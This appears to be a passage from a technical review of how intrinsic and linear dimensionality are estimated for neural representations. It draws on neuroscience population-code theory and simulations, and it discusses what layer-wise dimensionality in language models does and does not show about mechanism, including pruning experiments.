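Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, interpret rising estimates in much the same way, as a sign that words are taking in context. They estimated intrinsic dimension separately for different parts of speech in 539 documents. A word such as "the" has little meaning of its own, so most of the variation in its representations has to come from the words around it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the estimate for prepositions peaked earliest, at layer 4. Pronouns and determiners had a peak at layer 9, and all categories had one at layer 15. In Gemma-2-2B,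 nouns and adjectives also peaked later than function words.

Vallisa and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to distinguish function words from content words. Its only inputs for each word were dimension estimates and measures of how the word's neighbours changed across layers, combined from four models. It was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% after they shuffled these inputs. The estimates clearly contain information about the type of word, but some of it may come from how often each word is repeated, as in the comparison of nouns and prepositions.

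### What makes the estimates rise

To find out what affects the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They recorded the last token's representation in every layer and computed GRIDE at six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

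The distances to near and far neighbours both grew with depth. In the early layers they grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards one and raised the estimates. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours seemed to grow slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for a cause. The ambient dimension could not explain the rise because it is 4,096 in every layer. The average cosine similarity between prompts stayed around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia as depth increased. But the vectors' lengths grew in much the same way as the distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model moves each prompt's last token into a different region as it adds context, and that this expansion produces the pattern in the estimates. They leave out the final layer, where normalization changes the lengths abruptly.

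Longer vectors alone can't explain the rise, because doubling the length of every activation doubles every distance and leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. The earlier example of a point with neighbours at 1.00 and 1.05 shows that the effect of growth depends on whether it multiplies the distances or adds to them.

| Change | New distances | Ratio | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
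| None | 1.00 and 1.05 | 1.050 | 20 |
| Both distances double | 2.00 and 2.10 | 1.050 | 20 |
| Both distances grow by 1 | 2.00 and 2.05 | 1.025 | 40 |
| Both squared distances grow by 3 | 2.000 and 2.025 | 1.013 | 79 |

Independent variation in many new directions, like noise, has the effect shown in the last row. It also makes vectors longer, so the lengths and the estimates can rise together without one causing the other. Schulte and Rügamer's results for convolutional networks support this, since the estimates rose in the early layers even though vector lengths tended to decrease with depth.

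### Dimension estimates and the spread of variance

Schulte and Rügamer also compared the GRIDE estimates with an entropy computed from the eigenvalues of the centred activations. Like the GRIDE estimates, this entropy doesn't change when the activations grow uniformly. In all three language models, the two measures looked very similar across layers, rising early and falling later. The same was true of the vision transformers and convolutional networks they tested. They therefore suggest interpreting intrinsic dimension estimates as reflecting how variance spreads over linear directions, rather than as the dimension of a manifold.

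There is a mathematical reason to expect some connection. If a cloud is normally distributed and its covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the squared distance between two random points has a mean of $2\sum_i\lambda_i$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$. The standard deviation as a fraction of the mean is

$$\frac{\sqrt{8\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{2\sum_i \lambda_i} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\mathrm{PR}}}.$$

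At a PR of 50, squared distances typically vary by 20% around their mean, and at a PR of 200, by 10%. Spreading variance over more directions therefore makes distances more similar, which tends to raise nearest-neighbour estimates. This formula describes random pairs of points, so it is only a guide to distances between neighbours. It should be most relevant when points are so sparse that a neighbourhood covers much of the cloud, as is likely with 10,000 points in tens of dimensions.

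The profiles themselves are weaker evidence. Many quantities could rise and then fall with depth, so two curves with similar shapes need not measure the same thing. The curves also did not match in the study of how language models represent time, where intrinsic dimension fell with depth in most models but the entropy-based effective rank rose.

A more direct test would run GRIDE on each layer's activations and on the same number of random points from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix. If the two profiles matched, the covariance matrix alone could explain the estimates. If they clearly differed, GRIDE would be detecting clusters, curvature or other structure that entropy misses.

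## Linear and nonlinear dimension compared: lessons from neural recordings

On a curved surface, linear dimensionality can exceed intrinsic dimension by any factor, even with unlimited data and no noise. Neuroscientists have calculated how large this gap should be for several ways brains may encode information. They have also checked estimators against known dimensions in simulated recordings, which is not possible with a language model's own activations.

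### One angle, many components

Many neurons respond most strongly to one value of a variable. A head-direction cell, for example, fires fastest when the animal faces a particular way. Suppose a population of units has preferred angles spread evenly around the circle, and the unit that prefers the angle $\alpha$ has the activity

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-\alpha)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the current angle and $\sigma$ is the width of the tuning. The angle determines the whole activation, so the activations form a closed curve, whose intrinsic dimension is 1 for any $\sigma$.

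To find the linear dimensionality, average the product of two units' activities over all angles. If their preferred angles differ by $\delta$, the result is proportional to $\exp(-\delta^2/4\sigma^2)$. It depends only on $\delta$, so the principal components are sine and cosine waves around the ring. The eigenvalue for a wave with $k$ cycles is proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2}.$$

Each frequency has a sine and a cosine, which gives two equal eigenvalues for every $k$ from 1 up. Centring removes $k=0$. The participation ratio is therefore

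$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{2\left(\sum_k e^{-\sigma^2k^2}\right)^2}{\sum_k e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}}.$$

At $\sigma=1$ radian (57 degrees), the two sums are 0.386 and 0.136, and the PR is 2.2. At $\sigma=0.1$ radians, they are 8.36 and 5.77, and the PR is 24.

| Tuning width (radians) | Intrinsic dimension | PR | Components for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 24 | 28 |
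| 0.01 | 1 | 250 | 277 |

With narrow tuning, two angles several widths apart activate different units, so their activations are nearly perpendicular and the curve has to keep turning in new directions as the angle changes. The curve that Gurnee and colleagues found for the line-length count in Claude 3.5 Haiku bends only moderately by comparison. Six components capture 95% of its variance, the same number as for the ring at $\sigma=0.5$.

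A nearest-neighbour estimator gives about 1 for every row of the table, but only with enough points. The squared distance between two activations is proportional to $1-\exp(-\delta^2/4\sigma^2)$, where $\delta$ is here the difference between their angles, so the distance levels off once $\delta$ is a few times $\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.01$ and only 100 random angles, a typical point has its two nearest neighbours 0.03 and 0.06 radians away. Its distances to their activations differ by a factor of only 1.057, which gives an estimated dimension of 18. With 10,000 angles, neighbours are close enough that the curve between them is nearly straight, and the estimate is about 1.

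### Exponential growth with the number of variables

The ring is the simplest case in a more general theory. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) proves that for two common kinds of neural code, linear dimensionality grows at least exponentially with the number of encoded variables. The paper measures linear dimensionality with a variance threshold, and the result holds for any threshold above half the variance, even with unlimited neurons, unlimited data and no noise.

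In the first kind of code, all units have tuning curves of the same shape, centred on different values. For one variable, the number of components is proportional to $1/\sigma$, as on the ring, whether or not the curves are Gaussian. Any sharply localized tuning gives many sizeable eigenvalues, because a function concentrated in a small region always has a broad range of frequencies.

For $D$ variables, each combination of $D$ whole-number frequencies has one eigenvalue. The eigenvalues shrink as the frequencies rise, but the number of combinations grows much faster. De and Chaudhuri calculate that, for broad Gaussian tuning to eight variables, capturing 95% of the variance takes more than 600,000 components.

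The PR grows in the same way, because the PRs for the separate variables multiply before centring. With $\sigma=0.1$, the PR is about 25 for one angle, 630 for two and 15,700 for three. A layer of 4,096 units could not encode three angles like this, since its PR cannot exceed the number of units. If each angle had its own ring of units instead, the PRs would add up to about 73. Linear dimensionality therefore depends on both how many variables a network encodes and how it combines them.

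The second kind of code multiplies a unit's responses to different variables. For example, attention may scale a neuron's response to an image. Each eigenvalue for the whole population is then a product of one eigenvalue from each variable, and every combination occurs. If $H$ is the entropy, in bits, of the eigenvalue shares for one variable, about $2^{DH}$ components hold most of the variance for $D$ variables. This number can be large even when tuning is broad. If each variable has only two components, with 90% and 10% of its variance, $H$ is 0.47, so 20 variables would need several hundred components.

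These theorems describe idealized tuning curves, and they apply better to some brain areas than others. Head-direction cells are broadly tuned to a single variable, so PCA may not overestimate their dimension by much. In contrast, some hippocampal place cells respond in less than 1% of a large environment. To explain why PCA has nevertheless worked well on so many recordings, De and Chaudhuri suggest that simple laboratory tasks may limit the measured dimension, and that some areas may use flatter codes, perhaps because those generalize better.

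### Tests on simulated recordings

If the true dimension is known, researchers can check which estimator recovers it. Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, began with firing rates from a monkey's motor cortex. They drew $d$ uncorrelated signals from these rates, mixed them at random into 96 channels and scaled each channel to run from 0 to 1. This gave flat data of dimension $d$. To curve the data, they passed each channel through

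$$f(x)=\frac{e^{ax}-1}{e^{a}-1},$$

where a larger $a$ means stronger curvature. The function is reversible, so it leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged. It is also severe at their main setting of $a=16$, where a channel at half its maximum drops to 0.03% of it.

They compared three linear methods (a 90% variance cutoff, the PR and parallel analysis) with three nonlinear ones (the MLE, TwoNN and a method based on how easily a plane can separate one point from the rest). All six were accurate on flat, noise-free data with $d=6$, though the variance cutoff had an advantage because the team had chosen 90% for working on such data. On the curved data, the MLE and TwoNN stayed accurate, but the linear methods greatly overestimated the dimension, by more than 400% in the worst case.

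Parallel analysis was the best of the linear methods. It remained accurate up to a curvature of about $a=8$, and on flat data it was correct for dimensions below 20. The nonlinear methods began to underestimate at much lower dimensions. On curved data, the MLE levelled off at about 13, however high the true dimension was.

Noise affected every method. When Altan and colleagues added noise with 1% of the signal's power to the curved data, the MLE and TwoNN overestimated the dimension by about 200%. To reduce the noise, the team then trained two neural networks, each of which compressed and reconstructed half of the channels. The training also pushed the two compressed versions to agree, which removes noise that the two halves do not share. With 20% noise, the estimates were still about twice the true value after denoising.

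Altan and colleagues conclude that a variance cutoff was the least accurate method they tested, and that parallel analysis is good enough for mildly noisy and mildly curved data. The result for the cutoff probably applies widely, because no fixed percentage can suit every spectrum. The success of parallel analysis may not extend to data with a smooth power-law spectrum, which has no boundary for the method to find. The flat simulated data did have one, because exactly $d$ of the eigenvalues were nonzero.

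### The same data with a newer estimator

Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, retested these simulated data with a method designed for high dimensions. It centres the points, scales each to length 1 and counts what fraction of all pairs lie within each distance $r$. For points spread evenly over a sphere, a formula gives this fraction for any $r$ and dimension, and the estimate is the dimension that best fits the measured fractions. Because the method uses all distances, it needs far fewer points than TwoNN. An earlier study recovered a dimension of about 200 from about 20 points.

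The formula assumes a flat, evenly spread cloud of points, so curvature raises the estimate. On a rolled sheet, it gave 2.73 instead of 2. Fadanni and colleagues therefore apply it to neighbourhoods of many sizes and discard those that look curved or fit the formula badly. They take the most common remaining estimate, which was 2.04 for the rolled sheet. The table gives their results for the simulated recordings.

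| True dimension | Parallel analysis, flat | TwoNN, flat | New method, flat | Parallel analysis, curved | TwoNN, curved | New method, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 23.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 10.4 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 11.5 | 16.2 |
| 40 | 29.3 | 6.5 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 13.2 | 17.4 |

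For flat data, the TwoNN estimate falls from 10.4 to 6.5 when the true dimension doubles from 20 to 40. TwoNN can therefore rank two datasets in the wrong order, which is worse than consistently underestimating their dimensions. The real firing rates differ greatly in variance, so the data vary too little along some of the 40 dimensions to distinguish them from small-scale noise. When the team gave all the signals equal variance, the new method recovered every dimension.

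On the curved 40-dimensional data, the new method estimated only 17.4 dimensions. Including the poorly fitting neighbourhoods raised the estimate to 48.7, but a researcher who did not know the true dimension would have no reason to prefer that setting. The paper also gives conflicting estimates for the curved 20-dimensional data, about 20.7 in the text and 16.2 in the table.

The team then trained small recurrent networks, each with 256 hidden units, on 20 simple tasks used in animal experiments. In one task, the network had to point in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. Two variables, the response angle and the time since the trial began, should almost suffice to describe the network's activity. The new method gave an estimate of 2.35 dimensions, the MLE gave 3.34, and parallel analysis and TwoNN both gave about 7.

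The two estimates of 7 have different causes. Parallel analysis counted the directions into which the curved surface bends, while TwoNN measured small-scale noise. After the team thinned the points so that neighbours were farther apart, TwoNN gave 2.05. If the team had used only parallel analysis and TwoNN, the agreement between a linear and a nonlinear method would have looked like strong evidence for seven dimensions.

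Retraining the networks from new starting points often changed the linear estimates for a task, while the new method's estimates were more stable. In this respect, intrinsic dimension was the better guide to the task. However, the team already knew which variables the tasks required and could check the estimates against them.

### How a simple task limits the measured dimension

An experiment can also make a high-dimensional system look simple. In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) ask whether recording more neurons would reveal more dimensions. They define neuronal task complexity as the range of a task variable divided by the distance over which the population's activity stays similar. For a task with several variables, they multiply these ratios. The PR cannot exceed the neuronal task complexity, however many neurons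 the researcher records.

The ring shows how the limit works. For narrow tuning, its PR is close to

$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma},$$

which is the full range of angles divided by a correlation distance of about $2.5\sigma$. If an experiment uses only angles within a one-radian arc, the PR at $\sigma=0.1$ drops from 24 to about 4. The units and their tuning are the same as before, but most of the curve never appears in the data.

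A PR close to the limit is therefore more informative about the task than about the brain, while one far below it suggests that the brain restricts the activity further. To test whether the task is limiting the dimension, researchers can make the task richer and see whether the dimension rises, as De and Chaudhuri recommend.

Recordings from visual cortex fit this prediction. In *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016) showed monkeys three films: moving stripes, a natural scene and random noise. Capturing 90% of the variance in the films' pixels took 24 components for the stripes, 64 for the natural scene and 459 for the noise, and the dimensionality of the neural responses followed the same order. In a separate test with stripes, responses to two neighbouring orientations needed 1.62 times as many dimensions as responses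 to one. Cowley and colleagues make only relative comparisons because the absolute numbers depend on the thresholds they chose.

The limit applies to the PR, which measures linear dimensionality. Fadanni and colleagues found that linear dimensionality in their recurrent networks was usually far above the intrinsic dimension. A ring can have a task complexity of 25 and still encode only one variable.

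### High-dimensional responses in visual cortex

When a mouse sees the same image twice, its neurons respond differently each time. Ordinary PCA mixes this variation with the differences between images. Stringer and colleagues (2019) separated the two with a method called cross-validated PCA. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in mouse visual cortex and showed 2,800 natural images twice each. The method finds the principal components from the first showing and then multiplies the responses from both showings. If $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the centred responses to image $j$ and $u_i$ is the $i$-th component, the variance due to the images along that component is

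$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}(u_i\cdot x_j)(u_i\cdot y_j),$$

where $P$ is the number of images. As with Oskin's two tables, independent noise averages out. If the images contribute a variance of 1 along a fixed direction and the noise contributes 3, ordinary PCA gives 4 and this product gives 1 on average.

Even without the noise, the linear dimensionality was around 1,000 for the 2,800 images and about 30 for a set of 32. Data with a large linear dimensionality can still have a small intrinsic one, as the ring shows. Fadanni and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data from one of the mice, keeping the directions that accounted for 99% of the image-related variance.

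Explaining 95% of the variance took about 1,200 components, but the participation ratio was only about 140. In two recordings, TwoNN estimated the intrinsic dimension at about 55 and 30, while the new method estimated it at 215 and 189. The authors put the overall figure at about 150, in line with the participation ratio. They found no sign of curvature and conclude that the responses form an essentially linear, high-dimensional manifold. They attribute the low TwoNN values to the method's tendency to underestimate high dimensions, and their simulations support this explanation.

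The evidence against a strongly curved, low-dimensional surface is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The team's test for curvature divides the distance from a neighbourhood's centre to the nearest point by the typical distance between neighbours, and counts a ratio above 2 as curved. For 100 random points on the ring with $\sigma=0.01$, the ratio is only about 1, so the test would classify this one-dimensional ring as flat. The points are so sparse that their activations are nearly perpendicular, like those of a high-dimensional cloud. With 2,800 images, the test could miss curvature in the mouse data for the same reason. The result does show that the responses have no simple low-dimensional shape at the spacing of these images.

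Later work found similar spectra in people. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) used brain scans of volunteers who each saw about 10,000 natural scenes several times. They found directions of shared variation with one set of images and measured the variance along them with another, which guards against noise and patterns specific to one set of images. They also averaged over groups of neighbouring components, which can reveal a weak signal that no single component shows clearly.

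Gauthaman and colleagues found that the variance followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of components. When they shuffled the image labels, the estimates averaged zero, as they should. They call the dimensionality of such a representation "ill-defined" because the number of components a study finds depends on how many images and recording channels it has.

This is true of the number of detectable components, but not of every measure. In one participant, the variance fell off as about $1/i^{1.6}$. If that law continued forever, the PR would settle at 4.5, while capturing 95% of the variance would take about 87 components and 99% about 1,270. Each of these numbers is well defined, but none marks a point beyond which no variance remains. The exponent also depends on the statistical method, so the team warns against comparing it directly with the one from mice.

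### What carries over to language models

The effect of curvature is geometric, so it applies to any network. If the PR of a language model's layer rises from 5 to 25, the model may be encoding more variables, or the same variables more finely. Only a measure that accounts for curvature, or an experiment on a known variable, can distinguish these cases.

The limit set by the task also applies to language models. Prompts written to one template vary in only a few ways, and if a model's activations change smoothly with those variations, their PR must be low. A researcher can test whether the prompts or the model keeps the PR low by adding more kinds of variation to the prompts. This is easier with language models than with animals, since running another 10,000 prompts takes little effort.

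Unrecorded neurons are not a problem in language models. In the simulations, parallel analysis needed at least 20 channels even for flat six-dimensional data, and any language model's layer has more than that.

Cross-validated PCA changes the most. Repeating a prompt is pointless, because $x_j$ and $y_j$ would be equal and the formula would reduce to ordinary PCA. Testing the components on new prompts is still useful. A researcher could also treat two paraphrases as two showings of the same image. The product would then measure the variance that the paraphrases share, including variance from any wording they have in common.

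*Less is More* (2025) added random noise to activations from the last layer of RoBERTa, a language model with 768 units per layer, and reports that the average TwoNN estimate was stable. It applied TwoNN to neighbourhoods of 128 points, drawn from 60,000 activations. In the simulated recordings, by contrast, noise with 1% of the signal's power tripled the estimates. The two results are compatible because the effect of noise depends on its size relative to the distance between neighbours, not on its share of the total variance.

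The ranking of the estimators applies least to language models. The simulations had 96 channels and at most 40 true dimensions, whereas language-model layers have thousands of units, smooth spectra, clusters of identical words and sometimes massive activations. TwoNN's failure at high dimensions is more relevant, because published estimates for last tokens are often in the tens, a range where the estimates in the simulations no longer tracked the true dimension.

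### Meaning and surface form

Lee and colleagues used the difference between the two kinds of dimension to study how language models combine words. They built 17-word sentences from a fixed template with 12 word categories, such as jobs, colours and animals, with 50 words in each. In one version, they chose each word independently, which gave 12 degrees of freedom. In the others, they tied neighbouring choices in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three degrees of freedom. If "strong" always comes with "Thai" and "doctor", for example, those three words amount to one choice. Each word was equally common in all versions.

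They also shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. This gave them eight datasets, each with five samples of 10,000 sentences. They ran these through seven Pythia models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, and recorded the last token's activations in every layer. They estimated the nonlinear dimension with TwoNN and took the linear dimension to be the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance.

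With normal word order, both measures rose with the number of degrees of freedom. Shuffling the words lowered the intrinsic dimension but raised the linear dimensionality. It also nearly removed the differences in intrinsic dimension between the four versions.

Lee and colleagues measured the superficial complexity of each dataset by its size after compression with gzip. The rank correlation between compressed size and linear dimensionality was 1.0 in Llama and Mistral, and between 0.86 and 0.96 in the four largest Pythia models. The correlation between compressed size and intrinsic dimension was between −0.36 and 0.05 in all nine models. They conclude that linear dimensionality reflects the form of the text, while intrinsic dimension reflects how its meaning is composed.

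Changes during training give some support to this. In three Pythia models, the intrinsic dimension dropped sharply shortly before training step 1,000 and then spread out across layers. At about the same time, performance on language tasks began to improve, and shuffling began to remove the differences in intrinsic dimension between the versions. The linear measure showed no such change in its response to shuffling. But many other things change early in training, so the timing alone does not show that the models had started to compose meanings.

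The weak correlations with intrinsic dimension are less informative than they look, because each compares only eight datasets and opposite trends can cancel out. Suppose the four shuffled datasets all have larger compressed files, and so more superficial complexity, than the four normal ones, but lower intrinsic dimensions. Even if intrinsic dimension rises perfectly with file size within each group, the overall rank correlation is −0.52. When the team pooled sentences of five different lengths, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6 in the three models they plotted, so intrinsic dimension was not independent of superficial complexity.

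The linear result also depends on the 99% variance cutoff. In Pythia-160M, the correlation between linear dimension and file size was −0.50 instead of strongly positive. A few coordinates with very large values dominated the variance, so fewer than 50 components accounted for 99% of it in the middle layers for shuffled text. The team reports that a 99.9% cutoff reduced the problem.

They also computed the PR but set it aside because it was often lower than the TwoNN estimate. They considered this impossible, since a manifold cannot have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it. But the PR does not count the dimensions of that space, so it can be lower than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a flat sheet ten times as long as it is wide has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a PR of 1.02. The PR results were therefore valid, and they might have shown whether linear dimensionality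 in general follows surface form or only the number of small components does.

Shuffling also changes the last word of each sentence, and the data contain only that word's activation. In normal order, every sentence ends in one of 50 jobs, so each ending occurs about 200 times. After shuffling, about 18% of sentences end in "the", and most of the others end in one of roughly 600 words, each about 12 times. This greater variety could spread the variance over more directions and raise the linear dimensionality. It also changes which activations are neighbours, and Osman and colleagues found that such a change can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension.

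This explanation is probably incomplete, because the gap in intrinsic dimension between normal and shuffled text grew with sentence length, and changing the last word would not obviously cause this. Shuffling every word except the last would test the explanation directly.

Other results also cast doubt on a clean division between form and meaning. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling raises intrinsic dimension when the point cloud consists of all the tokens of one text. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) grouped tokens by surface and syntactic properties and found systematic differences in both linear and nonlinear dimension. If intrinsic dimension reflected only meaning, it should not have varied with surface properties.

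## Whether a difference in dimensionality supports a mechanistic claim

Researchers seldom stop at reporting that one layer has a higher dimensionality than another. They usually go on to say that the layer compresses its input, or analyses grammar, or needs more capacity. Getting from the number to a claim about how the network works takes five premises:

1. The estimates differ reliably.
2. The difference comes from the network and not from the inputs.
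3. The network uses the variance that the estimate measures.
4. One mechanism explains the difference better than its rivals do.
5. An intervention on that mechanism has the predicted effect.

Repeated measurements can establish a reliable difference, but each of the other premises needs evidence of its own.

### Reliable differences and where they come from

The amount of repetition needed depends on the claim. For a claim about one trained model, the difference should persist when the researcher changes the documents and the estimator. A claim about a design or a training method also requires repeating the training with several random seeds. Oskin's eight models differed only in their seeds, yet their PRs ranged from 30 to 107.

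Inputs are harder to rule out as the source of a difference, because every point cloud depends on both the network and the text. When Osman and colleagues matched the number of distinct words, for example, prepositions overtook nouns in intrinsic dimension. Comparing layers partly avoids this problem, since the same texts can pass through every layer. To compare kinds of text, the researcher has to match them on length, vocabulary and source. An untrained copy of the network is another useful control, because if its profile has the same shape, training did not create that shape.

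### One function, many dimensionalities

Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated units, each with a variance of 1, so its PR is 10. Now multiply the first unit's activity by 10, and divide by 10 every weight through which the next layer reads that unit. If $h$ is the activation, $W$ the next layer's weights and $S$ the diagonal matrix that does the stretching, then

$$Wh = (WS^{-1})(Sh),$$

so the output is the same for every input. But the first unit now has a variance of 100, and the PR is

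$$\frac{(100+9)^2}{100^2+9} \approx 1.19.$$

The effective rank falls from 10 to 1.6, and the number of components needed for 90% of the variance falls from 9 to 1. Only the strict rank stays at 10. A nearest-neighbour estimate can fall too, if the stretch is large compared with the spacing between points, even though the true intrinsic dimension cannot change. Someone who compared the two networks by their PRs might conclude that only one compresses its input to almost a single dimension, even though both compute the same function.

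Other changes that preserve the network's function also alter the PR. Making 100 copies of the first unit and dividing its outgoing weights among them also gives a PR of 1.19. Adding 90 independent units that no later layer reads raises the PR from 10 to 100. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes reduces to these three operations: scaling, duplicating and adding features. It also shows that wider networks can vary their representations more without changing their function. For ReLU networks, the paper measures how closely the pattern of similarities between activations can match a fixed reference, such as a brain recording. The possible range grows with width until it reaches limits that do not depend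 on the network's function.

Networks with the same hidden layer can also compute different functions. For example, suppose two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a hidden layer has three units that hold $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product. The units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the PR is 3. A weighted sum of these units plus a constant can give any of the 16 logical functions of two inputs, including "both", "either" and "exactly one". The 16 networks that compute these functions have identical hidden activations, so any measure of the hidden layer's dimensionality has the same value for all of them.

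Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out both directions for two-layer linear networks, where any invertible matrix can replace $S$. They also took a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until together they looked like a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted label for every training image stayed the same.

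In Llama and Qwen language models, the stretch cancels exactly inside the gated feed-forward networks. These networks multiply two sets of values together, one of which is a linear function of the input, and then project the products back to the residual stream. Multiplying one row of the linear part by 10 and dividing the matching weights of the projection by 10 leaves the output unchanged. In the residual stream itself, the stretch does not cancel exactly, because normalization rescales each vector by its overall size, and stretching one coordinate changes that size.

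### When geometry does follow function

These constructions show what is possible, which may be very different from what training produces. Suppose each of the ten units originally contributes 1 to the total squared size of the activations and 1 to that of the weights that read them. Stretching the layer raises the sum of the two totals from 20 to about 118. Braun and colleagues prove that in two-layer linear networks, suitably scaled random noise in the weights raises the expected loss in proportion to this sum. The need to tolerate such noise should therefore favour the original layer over the stretched one. Tolerance of noisy inputs and accuracy on new data favour neither version.

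When Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights of the digit-recognition networks, the versions with rescaled, duplicated or unread units also lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out over the copies.

Theiss and colleagues reach a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If such a network computes its function with the smallest possible weights, and some further conditions hold, its geometry is unique, and each feature's weight in that geometry matches the size of its contribution to the output. Dimensionality would then indicate how evenly the output depends on the different features, but it would not identify the features or show how the network combines them.

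Nobody has shown that language models meet these conditions. Many were trained with a penalty on large weights, which moves them closer to meeting the conditions. But in some layers, massive activations put nearly all the variance along one direction that mostly marks the first token.

### Variance that the network uses

Removing directions and seeing how the output changes is a more direct way to find out which variance matters. Delisle and Tan did this for PC1. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) did it for whole spectra, mainly in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the residual stream with attention and feed-forward network outputs, using 10 million activations of each type.

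The attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the layer's width, compared with around 90% for the other two. These percentages are higher than they would be if the formula used eigenvalues instead of singular values. The gap also appeared in other layers, on other datasets, and in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

Wang and colleagues then set each type of activation to zero and restored its components one by one, starting with the largest. For attention outputs, 39.1% of the dimensions (about 1,600) were enough to recover more than 99% of the lost performance. The same recovery took 95.3% of the dimensions for feed-forward outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

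The low dimensionality of the attention outputs is therefore functionally real, in that the model performs almost as well without the other 60% of the directions. In the residual stream, by contrast, nearly all directions matter, including many with so little variance that they hardly affect the PR. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* reached a similar conclusion.

Wang and colleagues also used this result to reduce the number of dead features in sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders often have many dead features, which they define as learned directions that never activate in 10 million tokens. In a published set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on the activations with the lowest effective rank had the most dead features. Wang and colleagues suspected that randomly initialized features mostly point outside the subspace the activations occupy, so they initialized the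 features inside the subspace spanned by the activations' leading components. For an autoencoder with a million features, the share of dead features fell from 87% to below 1%.

At a million features, the new starting directions alone left many features dead, more than an existing remedy did. The share of dead features dropped below 1% only when the team also switched to an optimizer that doesn't update a feature's momentum while the feature is inactive. With about 33,000 features, the new starting directions alone were nearly enough. They helped little on activations without a clear low-rank structure, as we would expect if low rank is part of the cause. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe the causal mechanism as unresolved and mention competition between features as one alternative.

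*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* also traces much of the low rank to the output matrix, through which each attention head writes its result using its own part of the matrix. The ICML 2026 abstract of the same title instead attributes the low rank to overlap between the subspaces that different heads write to. The two accounts are compatible, since overlapping heads are one way for the output matrix to flatten some directions. Neither explains what the heads compute. Two models could have the same overlap even if the heads copied names in one and matched brackets in the other.

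### Pruning by measured dimension

Kim went further than most by using a dimensionality profile to redesign models. The study covered 58 models from 14 families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and measured the activations in every feed-forward network just before the projection back to the residual stream. Kim defined a layer's dimensionality as the smallest number of principal components that reproduces its activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Kim calls this intrinsic dimensionality, but it is a linear measure.

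In 76% of the models, the middle third of the layers used a larger share of their width than the outer thirds did. Most of the exceptions were small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, or came from families where the share was fairly even across layers, such as OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. An untrained copy of Qwen2.5-3B used about 91% of its width on average, with no increase in the middle layers, so training creates this pattern.

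The measurements used about 100,000 tokens from only 50 sequences, which could bias the absolute counts. The shape of the profile seems more reliable. For Qwen3-8B, Kim repeated the measurement on five English text collections and a Chinese one, and the profiles correlated at 0.94 or higher. Chinese text raised the average by 6.4% of the width but left the shape nearly unchanged.

Kim then pruned four models, making each feed-forward layer as wide as its measured dimensionality. A second version of each model had the same total width spread evenly across the layers, and a third had the profile inverted, so that layers with high dimensionality became narrow. Kim trained each pruned model on about 1.6 billion tokens to imitate the original. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks.

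| Model | Original | Measured widths | Uniform widths | Inverted widths | Gain over uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.23 | 67.48 | 65.20 | 62.85 | 2.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.49 | 60.10 | 57.59 | 54.58 | 2.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.56 | 54.24 | 53.36 | 52.19 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.42 | 61.83 | 61.31 | 60.84 | 0.52 |

The order is the same in all four models. It also held when Qwen2.5-3B trained on ordinary text prediction instead of imitation, and when the Qwen3-8B versions went through another round of instruction tuning. The inverted widths are a good control because they are just as uneven as the measured ones but do worst, so unevenness alone cannot explain the gain.

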